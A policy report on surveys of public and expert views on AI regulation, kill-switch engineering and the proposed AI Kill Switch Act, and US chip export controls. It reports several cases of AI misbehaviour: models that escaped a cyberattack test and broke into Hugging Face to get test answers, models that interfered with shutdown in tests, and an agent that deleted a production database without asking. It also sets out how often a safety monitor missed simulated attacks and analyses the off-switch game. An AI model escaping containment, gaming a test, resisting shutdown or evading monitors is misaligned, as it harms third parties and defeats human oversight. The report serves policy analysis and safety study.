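Pew asked about regulation in general. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes an October 2023 survey with more specific questions. AI experts and registered US voters judged the likelihood of 18 risks, from misinformation and systemic bias to the collapse of civilisation, and how much harm each would do. Both groups also said which policies they preferred.

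Voters considered the risks both more likely and more harmful than experts did, and they wanted slower AI development. The two differences reinforce each other if people judge a danger by multiplying them:

perceived risk = likelihood × impact

For example, if voters rated a risk as 30% more likely than experts did and its impact as 30% greater, they would perceive about 69% more risk overall (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69). Moderate disagreements about likelihood and impact can therefore produce a large disagreement about how cautious to be.

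That the public wants slower development than experts do doesn't mean that experts wanted AI to speed up or were content with its pace. The experts' answers are also more likely to be out of date than the public's. Labow's figures for September 2026 suggest that the public still favours caution, but some leaders and employees of AI companies have since moved in the same direction, so a new survey might find a smaller gap.

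Experts and voters both preferred international oversight to oversight by national governments or companies. This is evidence that the two groups can rank the options the same way even when they disagree about the size of the danger. However, neither Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment nor the Fox News poll found that Americans clearly preferred international oversight.

### AI that might have experiences

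The clearest gap on policy comes from a survey on an unusual subject. In May 2024, 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 US adults answered the same questions about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that could feel pleasure or pain, or perceive the world from their own point of view. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports these answers on what governments and developers should do:

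| Statement | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should regulate such systems immediately | 66% agreed | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed |
| Governments should ban them | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed | 66% disagreed |
| Governments should never regulate them | 70% disagreed | 78% disagreed |
| Developers should never choose to build them | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed |
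| Developers should start implementing safeguards now | 85% agreed | 68% agreed |

Each person saw seven of the fourteen statements, chosen at random, so roughly 290 researchers and 410 members of the public judged each one. With samples of that size, chance could produce a difference of about 7 points between the two groups, far less than the 25-point difference on immediate regulation.

The researchers rejected "never" regulating at least as firmly as the public did, and the two groups disagreed mainly about whether to act immediately. An AI researcher who thinks such systems are decades away could reasonably want rules later and consider a law now premature.

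However, the two groups had similar expectations about when such systems would exist. The median researcher put the chance that one existed already at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034, while the median member of the public said 5% and 30%. Across all the forecasts combined, the groups did not differ significantly. The public wanted faster action despite expecting the systems at roughly the same time, so the disagreement must have come from something else, such as how harmful people thought the systems would be or how much they minded regulating too early.

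The "never regulate" statement also helps check for acquiescence bias, because respondents who agreed with everything would have accepted both immediate regulation and no regulation. Since 70% of the public rejected the statement, careless agreement can't explain most of the public support for regulation.

The survey's subject is too narrow for its results to represent opinions about AI safety measures in general. The systems are hypothetical, and a respondent might want to regulate them to protect people, to protect the systems from suffering, or both. The statement about safeguards, which had the most support, did not specify the risks or who would face them. The survey is weaker evidence of how many people want any particular law than of a general pattern, in which the public wants to act sooner than experts and is more willing to forbid things.

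### Local officials

Policymakers are often neither AI experts nor typical members of the public. In a survey of local policymakers in the United States, conducted in 2022 and again in 2023, a majority supported government oversight of AI and favoured specific policies on matters such as data privacy and unemployment caused by AI. They expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to help with innovation and infrastructure.

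Many of these officials said they felt unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials have no power over chip exports and little over how companies test frontier models, so their opinions matter more for local uses of AI than for the measures that voters were asked about in 2026. They answered different questions from Pew's two groups, but like both groups, they wanted more oversight and doubted that government was ready to provide it.

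### How much the make-up of the expert sample matters

Some of the gap in optimism has nothing to do with expertise. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. For the overall figure to be 56%, the share of men, m, must satisfy

63m + 36(1 − m) = 56

which gives m ≈ 0.74, so about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would have been positive. Gender therefore accounts for roughly 6 of the 39 points between experts and the public. The other 33 need another explanation, and the most obvious candidates are that experts know more about AI, have more to gain from it, or see its risks differently.

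### Knowledge

Well-informed members of the public are often more optimistic about AI than others, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *What does the public think about AI*, although they can also worry more about particular risks or uses. Their greater optimism would be expected if knowledge made experts optimistic. In Pew's survey, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among users, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful.

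Knowing more about AI may give people more reasons to fear it as well as more reasons to welcome it. Pew Research Center found that 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. This is probably because experts had more faith in the technology. 51% of them thought AI would already do better than people at driving someone from one place to another, compared with 19% of the public.

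The public is also less sure of its opinions. A third of adults didn't know whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. But uncertainty explains little of the gap in optimism. Excluding those who were unsure about AI's effect on the country, 20% of the public and 60% of experts expected it to be positive, so the gap is still about 40 points.

Knowledge seems to make even less difference to whether people want regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October 2026 and 12% wanted less. The heaviest users of AI also overwhelmingly wanted more. Navigator is a progressive polling project, and people who use AI often don't necessarily understand it. But Pew's experts, who do understand it, gave a similar answer in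 2024, and so did local officials who felt badly informed. Lack of knowledge about AI is therefore probably not the only reason Americans want it regulated.

Knowledge could still affect opinions about particular measures. People can think that the government is doing too little without any technical training, but they need some to judge whether a test can detect a dangerous ability.

### Personal stake

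Experts have more to gain from AI than most people do. Three-quarters of the experts Pew surveyed expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 56% of the public. An expert's income and status may depend on the growth of AI, which an office worker may see as a threat.

Comparing experts with different employers gives a rough test of how much this matters.

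| Answer | Public | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country will be positive | 17% | 55% | 63% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 45% | 54% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them | 24% | 75% | 80% |
| Little or no confidence in companies | 59% | 60% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in the government | 62% | 56% | 48% |

Working for a company explains little of the gap in optimism between experts and the public. University experts were 8 percentage points less likely than company experts to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country, but 38 points more likely than the public.

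University experts distrusted companies almost exactly as much as the public did, but experts in the private sector were much more trusting. Those in the private sector may know more about how carefully their employers work, or they may not want to think badly of them. Either way, a survey that included more company staff would have reported a larger gap between experts and the public on whether companies can be left to regulate themselves.

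This comparison can't rule out the influence of a broader stake in AI. University researchers may receive grants from AI companies, hope to work for one, or enjoy the subject they have spent years studying. People who were optimistic about AI may also have been more likely to choose it as a career, in which case their optimism came before their stake in the industry.

McClain and colleagues do not divide answers by employer for the question about too much or too little regulation, where that breakdown would be most useful. The result could be surprising, since company staff in the 2023 survey of AGI safety practices supported the practices more strongly than academics did. The companies may already have followed some of those practices, so the proposals would have required little change from them.

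### Views of risk

The public is not more worried than experts about everything. The shares who told Pew that they were extremely or very concerned about four possible harms were as follows:

| Harm | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |

About 61% of experts expected AI to have a negative effect on elections over the next 20 years, compared with 50% of the public. Shared worries like this may be why the two groups gave such similar answers about regulation. Someone who is optimistic about AI in medicine can still want the government to deal with false information and discrimination.

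The groups differed more on severe harm. About 35% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 20% of experts. The public was also more likely to expect AI to think on its own, by about 40% to 25%. Both results are consistent with the survey of 18 risks, in which voters perceived more danger and wanted slower development.

Perceived danger probably explains only part of the disagreement over policy. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought that AI systems with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. That 13-point gap is about half the gap on immediate regulation. People who see the same danger can still disagree about whether it is worse to regulate too hastily or too late, which is partly a question of values.

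Trust may also affect which safety measures people support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) notes that researchers have neglected the relationship between perceived risk and trust in AI companies and regulators. People who are worried about AI may prefer a licensing system if they trust the government to run it well, and a ban if they don't.

If views of risk drive support, the gap between public and expert support should vary by measure. The public and the kind of experts Pew surveyed should agree most about rules against harms that worry both groups, such as inaccurate information. They should disagree more about a kill switch, because its main purpose is to stop a system that is acting dangerously on its own. Safety researchers could be an exception, since many of them take that danger more seriously than the average conference speaker.

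### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies seems to include identically worded questions for both groups about kill switches, export controls and mandatory testing. The AI Policy Institute presented its off-switch statement only to likely voters. Pew's question about regulation is broad enough to cover both biased hiring software and biological weapons. The survey of 18 risks comes closer with its questions about pace and oversight, but someone who wants slower development may not want a law that requires safety tests.

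A direct comparison would not need an enormous sample. For two random samples, the margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that support a measure and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. If 86% of 1,000 voters and 76% of 300 experts supported an off switch, the 10-point gap would have a margin of about 5 points, enough to establish that the groups differed. At the 13% response rate that Pew achieved, finding 300 experts would take about 2,300 invitations. The researchers could then also ask both groups whether each measure would work and whether Congress would pass it.

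## Kill switches in law and practice

Nobody can yet guarantee the off switch that 86% of voters wanted in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. To stop a dangerous system, someone has to notice the problem in time, and someone with authority has to order a shutdown. The people who carry out the order have to reach every running copy, and the system must not be able to prevent them. If these steps were independent, the chance of success would be

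P(success) = P(noticed in time) × P(ordered) × P(every copy reached) × P(system can't prevent it)

If each step had a 90% chance of success, a shutdown would succeed about 66% of the time. Noticing the danger in time is hard with any system, and reaching every copy ranges from easy to nearly impossible, depending on the system.

### Where someone could stop a system

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a powerful model cannot be shut down by unplugging one machine, because it runs on many computers at once. The easiest place to stop it is usually the developer's own service. Customers of a hosted model never receive the model itself, and instead send requests to computers that the developer runs or rents. The developer can therefore refuse requests from one account, block a particular use, or stop answering everyone.

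At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disagreed with the order but announced the same day that it was removing access for all users (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions later that month, and the models became available again.

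A developer that cooperates can evidently withdraw a hosted model very quickly, even one with hundreds of millions of users, but it may not be able to do so selectively.

Some tools are narrower. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce. It lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs to do its work. The underlying model keeps running for everyone else.

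A data-centre operator can also cut the power or the network connection. This works even if the developer refuses to help or has lost control of the software. But it may also disrupt payment systems or medical records hosted in the same building, and a model that runs in several data centres will keep running in the others. Disconnecting only the network is sometimes better, because it isolates the system without destroying evidence that investigators might need.

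Controls built into chips could reach further. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Withholding authorisation would stop a system running on these chips even if nobody knew where it was. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Chips already in use without the mechanism would be unaffected. Whoever controlled the authorisations could also turn off a large share of the world's AI computing, which would make them an obvious target for hackers.

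### Copies that nobody can recall

None of a developer's controls work on copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, because those copies run without the developer's servers. The developer can take down the download page, but it can't find, repair or delete existing copies. Users can modify the model, remove its safeguards and share the new version.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and the lead sponsor of a federal kill-switch bill, acknowledges that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He says so in a CNBC report that his office republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The same report describes Chinese open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as quickly catching up with the leading American ones. If they do catch up, an off switch for hosted models will cover a shrinking share of the most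 powerful systems.

Models beyond the developer's reach also have advantages. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model, for example, won't lose it because of a government order to the developer. But the last reliable chance to stop an open-weight model comes before its release, so anyone who wants a guaranteed off switch for every powerful system would have to oppose releasing the most powerful open-weight models. The poll did not ask voters whether they would oppose such releases.

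### Noticing in time

A kill switch helps only if someone knows that it is needed. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were trying to obtain the answers to the test.

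OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity internally, while Hugging Face's team detected the intruder and stopped it on its own systems. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The problem was that nobody stepped in before the models had reached another company. OpenAI mentions no difficulty in switching them off in its account of the incident.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had already studied that incident when it made the claim, so this is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one. OpenAI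 eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic, which would save time but remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, give a better idea of how often monitoring fails. The company tested its monitor ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Axios reports that the monitor never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. The other twelve must each have been caught between one and nine times, so the monitor detected between 92 and 188 of the 400 attempts, or 23% to 47%. Ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot than attacks designed for a test, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about.

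### Whether a system would accept being switched off

Shutdown becomes harder if the system has a reason to avoid it. The AI Policy Institute notes that academics regarded reliable shutdown as an open problem before the current generation of models. One of the papers it cites, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, examines when a machine would have an incentive to leave its off switch enabled.

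In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person, u. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0. A person who always judged correctly would allow the action only if u was positive, so the robot's options are worth

- acting: E[u]
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the person: E[max(u, 0)]

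Deferring is never worse than the other two options, because the person blocks the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, while deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot whose goal was to do what was best for the person would therefore leave the person in control of the switch.

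Real people make mistakes. If the person errs with probability e, they sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one, and deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This beats acting only when e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot believes that the action is good with probability p, acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e, so deferring is better when

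e < 1 − p

The robot will defer to a person only if the person's chance of making a mistake is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. A robot that is 60% sure will accept the judgement of someone who is wrong up to 40% of the time. One that is 95% sure will accept an error rate of only 5%. This would be harmless if the robot's confidence were always justified, but an off switch matters most when a system is confident and wrong.

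The game also assumes that the robot cares about the person's interests and knows that it might have misunderstood them. Developers have no reliable way to build either property into a language model. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), which the institute also cites, proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when that means giving up other things they value.

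In controlled tests, some frontier models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. For now, this is a limited concern because staff can cut the power to a known set of servers without relying on the model to comply. It would be far more serious if a model had copied itself elsewhere.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and give the department a new emergency power.

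| Subject | What the bill says |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Required capability | Stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down |
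| Reporting | Within 15 days of learning about a covered incident |
| Who can give an order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the country's intelligence chief |
| Appeals | A request for reconsideration within 48 hours, which doesn't suspend the order, or a petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Maximum penalties | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

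The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The bill also covers a system that conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. It covers loss of control too, which it defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

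The trigger based on deaths and damage requires a disaster, but the definition of loss of control has no minimum level of harm. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes a misbehaving AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April without asking first. That could arguably count as pursuing an unintended goal, if the system was large enough. The main safeguard against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

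A company ordered to shut down a model under the bill would have to preserve the model's weights and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance, for example through an audit or an on-site inspection. Preserving the weights makes a mistaken order reversible and helps investigators, but somebody then has to keep a dangerous model secure.

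The deadlines suit an investigation better than an emergency. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, whereas OpenAI gives its own staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The department might learn of a serious incident sooner from a victim or the press. But in most fast-moving emergencies, the company would have to shut the system down itself, and the bill would help most by making sure it could.

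Penalties would affect companies very differently. A company just meeting the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, and even the lower maximum fine would exceed that. A company earning $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day, and the higher fine would use up roughly a third of that. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would probably worry the largest companies more than a fine.

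Few companies would have to comply with the AI Kill Switch Act. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, reads the bill as aimed at frontier developers and the first companies to build systems on their models. She thinks its revenue threshold should reassure businesses that only use AI.

The thresholds may also leave out some systems that the sponsors want to cover. Read literally, the revenue test applies to each system separately, so a model released in 2027 could not qualify until 2028, however powerful it was. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before reaching the cost test's $100 million threshold. The bill requires the department to update its definitions every year, which would give officials a chance to close both gaps.

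### Two incidents that the bill might not have covered

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The bill's emergency power probably would not have applied to either.

The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes this exclusion and adds that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. The department could argue that the test stopped being structured once the models left their controlled environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, but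 the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could accept or reject that argument.

The bill's drafters probably did not have this breach in mind, which may explain the poor fit. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The breach did, however, give the drafters a reason to introduce the bill that week.

The Anthropic case is a poor fit for a different reason. The company believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The bill's triggers mostly describe systems that act against their developers' or operators' intentions, not people who misuse them, and they require an incident to have already occurred. Lieu's stronger argument is that the government had to improvise with trade law, which offered no defined risk thresholds or intermediate options. Anthropic agrees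 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It says the June letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

### How the bill compares with the poll

Lieu's office cites the AI Policy Institute's poll as showing that 86% of voters support "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The poll was less specific than this suggests, because voters saw one sentence that did not mention companies, a government department or fines.

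| | The statement voters saw | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | "The most powerful AI systems" | Expensive, commercially successful systems offered to others, but not open-weight models |
| Reliability | "Guaranteed" | A capability to shut down, with government checks after an order |
| Who decides | Not stated | The company, or Homeland Security after an incident |
| What "off" means | Not stated | Anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown |

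The bill is weaker than the poll's wording in some ways and stronger in others. For example, it doesn't explicitly require companies to rehearse a shutdown, so the first real test of a switch could be an emergency. But it would let a cabinet secretary turn off a product that millions of people use. Verasight provides better evidence of support for that power. It found that 80% of adults would let federal authorities block a system found to pose a risk, although the question was about authority in general and didn't name a department. The 86% shows that voters like the bill's aim, but it is unknown whether they would still like it after reading about the exclusions or the possible disruption.

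### Supporters, critics and prospects

An earlier bill, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. The state legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out models by cost and size when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to Lieu's bill. SB 1047 was stronger in that it would have applied from before training began and covered models that a developer used only internally. But it covered only copies under the developer's control, so it wouldn't have provided a way to recall open-weight models either.

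Supporters of the federal bill compare it with ordinary product safety rules. Lieu notes that factories, subways and jet skis have kill switches, and that federal agencies already recall contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison fits the legal power well but the engineering less well. Car makers can recall cars because they know roughly who owns them, and a car doesn't conceal its defects, as an AI system might.

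Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that control will also help the industry, because developers who can stop their agents will win customers. TechTarget provides some evidence for this, reporting that some companies already ask for similar powers in their contracts with AI vendors. But if customers can get an off switch by asking for one, the case for the law rests more on protecting everyone else, including companies like Hugging Face that never agreed to take part in a test.

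Critics worry that using a kill switch could itself cause harm. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The Washington Examiner published an objection titled *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. The danger to infrastructure is plausible. If hospitals and electricity companies depended on the same model, an order meant to stop one rogue agent could disrupt all of them, and an attacker who controlled the switch could disrupt them deliberately.

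The bill partly addresses the harm that a shutdown could itself cause. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as gentler measures such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version. But the emergency section requires only that an order fit the incident. Adding a duty to that section to weigh the harm from a shutdown would answer much of the criticism without weakening the power. The objection is also much stronger against turning off a whole model than against suspending one account, and the bill would require companies to be able to do both.

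Bhargava expects some opposition over cost, because shutdown functions are expensive to build and some existing systems lack them. Anthropic's experience in June suggests that large developers can already manage the crudest kind of shutdown, so most of the new cost would probably come from selective controls and from products built on top of the models.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If that fails, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will be in a better position to promote it because House Democrats, who will control the House from January, elected him caucus chair on November 18. President Trump has also endorsed the general idea. An interviewer asked him in April whether AI needed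 safeguards or a kill switch, and Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes him as answering "there should be". Like the voters in the poll, he was responding to the idea of a switch, not to a bill that specified who could use it.

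## Export controls in law and practice

Export controls drew less support than an off switch in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, but they are much closer to becoming law than the kill-switch bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on December 8. The bill contains versions of all three chip bills that the institute asked voters about. Specialists disagree about whether such controls hold China back or push it to make its own chips sooner, which is a separate question from whether holding China back would make AI safer.

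### Where a control can apply

A government can restrict the machines that make chips, the finished chips, remote use of chips in foreign data centres, or AI models themselves.

| Stage | What the control limits | American example | An obvious way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Machines, parts and maintenance | MATCH Act | Buying from a country with looser rules |
| Finished chips | Sales of chips above a performance limit | Licences for Nvidia and AMD data-centre chips | Smuggling through a third country |
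| Remote use | Renting out computing power | November 2026 rule on data centres | Renting through a front company |
| Models | Transfer of a model, or access to it | June 2026 order to Anthropic | Using an open-weight model |

The United States can't run most of these controls alone. American companies design the leading chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes many of them, and Japanese and Dutch companies supply much of the chipmaking equipment, as Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*.

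Controls at the first three stages all aim to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, which comes from four sources:

computing power = Chinese-made chips + licensed imports + smuggled chips + capacity rented abroad

A company that can't get an import licence for chips may buy from Huawei, rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia or pay a smuggler, so the number of chips that a control blocks overstates its effect. Controls work at different speeds. Refusing a licence keeps chips out of China immediately, while a ban on new chip-making machines may take years to have an effect, because factories can keep using the machines they have.

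### Two different aims

Export controls can protect a country's lead over a rival and reduce the danger from AI, but a control can do one without the other. If the United States kept every advanced chip out of China, it would protect its lead, but American companies could still cause a disaster by building an AI system that nobody could control. A rule that developers everywhere had to pass a safety inspection before buying chips could reduce the danger, but American companies might lose their lead while they waited for the inspectors.

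The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) is mainly about military use and America's lead. Before approving a sale of advanced chips to a Chinese company, officials would have to certify, among other things, that the buyer does not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that the sale would not harm America's lead in total installed computing power. None of the certifications covers whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities or can shut them down.

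The best argument that a lead also improves safety is that it gives developers time for extra testing. If American developers are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on it without a Chinese company overtaking them. But they have to choose to use the time that way, and they also compete with one another. A company that is six months ahead of China but two weeks ahead of its nearest American rival can spend only two weeks on extra testing before that rival catches up.

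Controls might also help by keeping the number of frontier developers small, since an agreement to limit AI development would be easier to enforce among a few companies. But China may be less willing to sign an agreement with a country that is trying to cut off its chips.

Polls rarely separate these aims. In the institute's second June poll, for example, 64% of voters preferred restricting chip sales "when national security requires it", while 25% preferred maximising exports. That wording leaves open when national security requires restrictions, which is the question specialists argue about.

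### Current American rules

The United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The rules sort chips mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Regulators also use performance density, which is roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This measure makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a powerful chip into several smaller ones.

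Until January 2026, the Commerce Department normally refused licences to sell chips like the H200 to China. It now considers applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The change does not cover Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. President Trump also imposed a 25% tariff on covered chips that pass through the United States on their way to customers abroad (Mayer Brown, 2026).

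Khawam reports that the January rule also caps shipments to China at half of a chip's sales in the United States and requires exporters to attest that their Chinese customers screen users to keep out the military. Even with that cap, China could buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice as many as its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

Officials have also tried to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. On May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months before that, although Trump officials dispute that there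 was a gap in the rules. Lawyers cited in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) also see the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction. But if officials needed to clarify the rule, some exporters had probably misread it, either by mistake or on purpose.

A rule that took effect on November 19 covers remote use of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United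 States are largely exempt from this second requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls.

### What the three bills would change

Most of these rules are executive decisions, so a president can reverse them, as Trump did with the H200. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more control. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to pass a version that divides chips into two groups.

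For chips like the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a sale, and Congress could pass a resolution to block it. This copies the system for arms sales, and Khawam's account of that system suggests Congress would rarely block a sale. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto a resolution and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The requirement would probably have more effect through delay and publicity, since officials would have to defend each sale to people who could embarrass them.

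Under the bill, the department would have to refuse every licence for chips that score 21,000 or more, and for chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 that score 4,800 or more. The lower limit is there to stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to score just below 21,000, as it designed its earlier H20 chip to fall just below the restrictions in force at the time.

The version in the defence bill seems milder. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The committee's version had no time limit, although officials could have revised the performance limits after about two years. McGuire added that the defence bill would require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would make it harder for a later administration to drop the November rule.

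The sponsors' original version of the MATCH Act would have banned sales of certain critical chipmaking machines anywhere in China, including immersion lithography systems, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Senator Andy Kim's office says it would also have cut off five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, from foreign equipment, servicing and technical support. The servicing ban matters because it would have affected machines that China already owns.

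Allied governments would have had 150 days to adopt similar controls. After that, the United States would have applied its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes lithography systems, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Lawmakers dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching machine early on, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports. McGuire said the defence bill softens the act further but would still stop exports of several advanced tools that companies can now sell to China.

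The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. Roll Call reports that the Senate version would require advanced chips to have location tracking, and would require exporters to tell the government if a chip had been diverted or tampered with. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a server in a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This check could reveal that a chip had moved from Singapore to Beijing, but not that a Chinese company was using a chip in Singapore over the internet.

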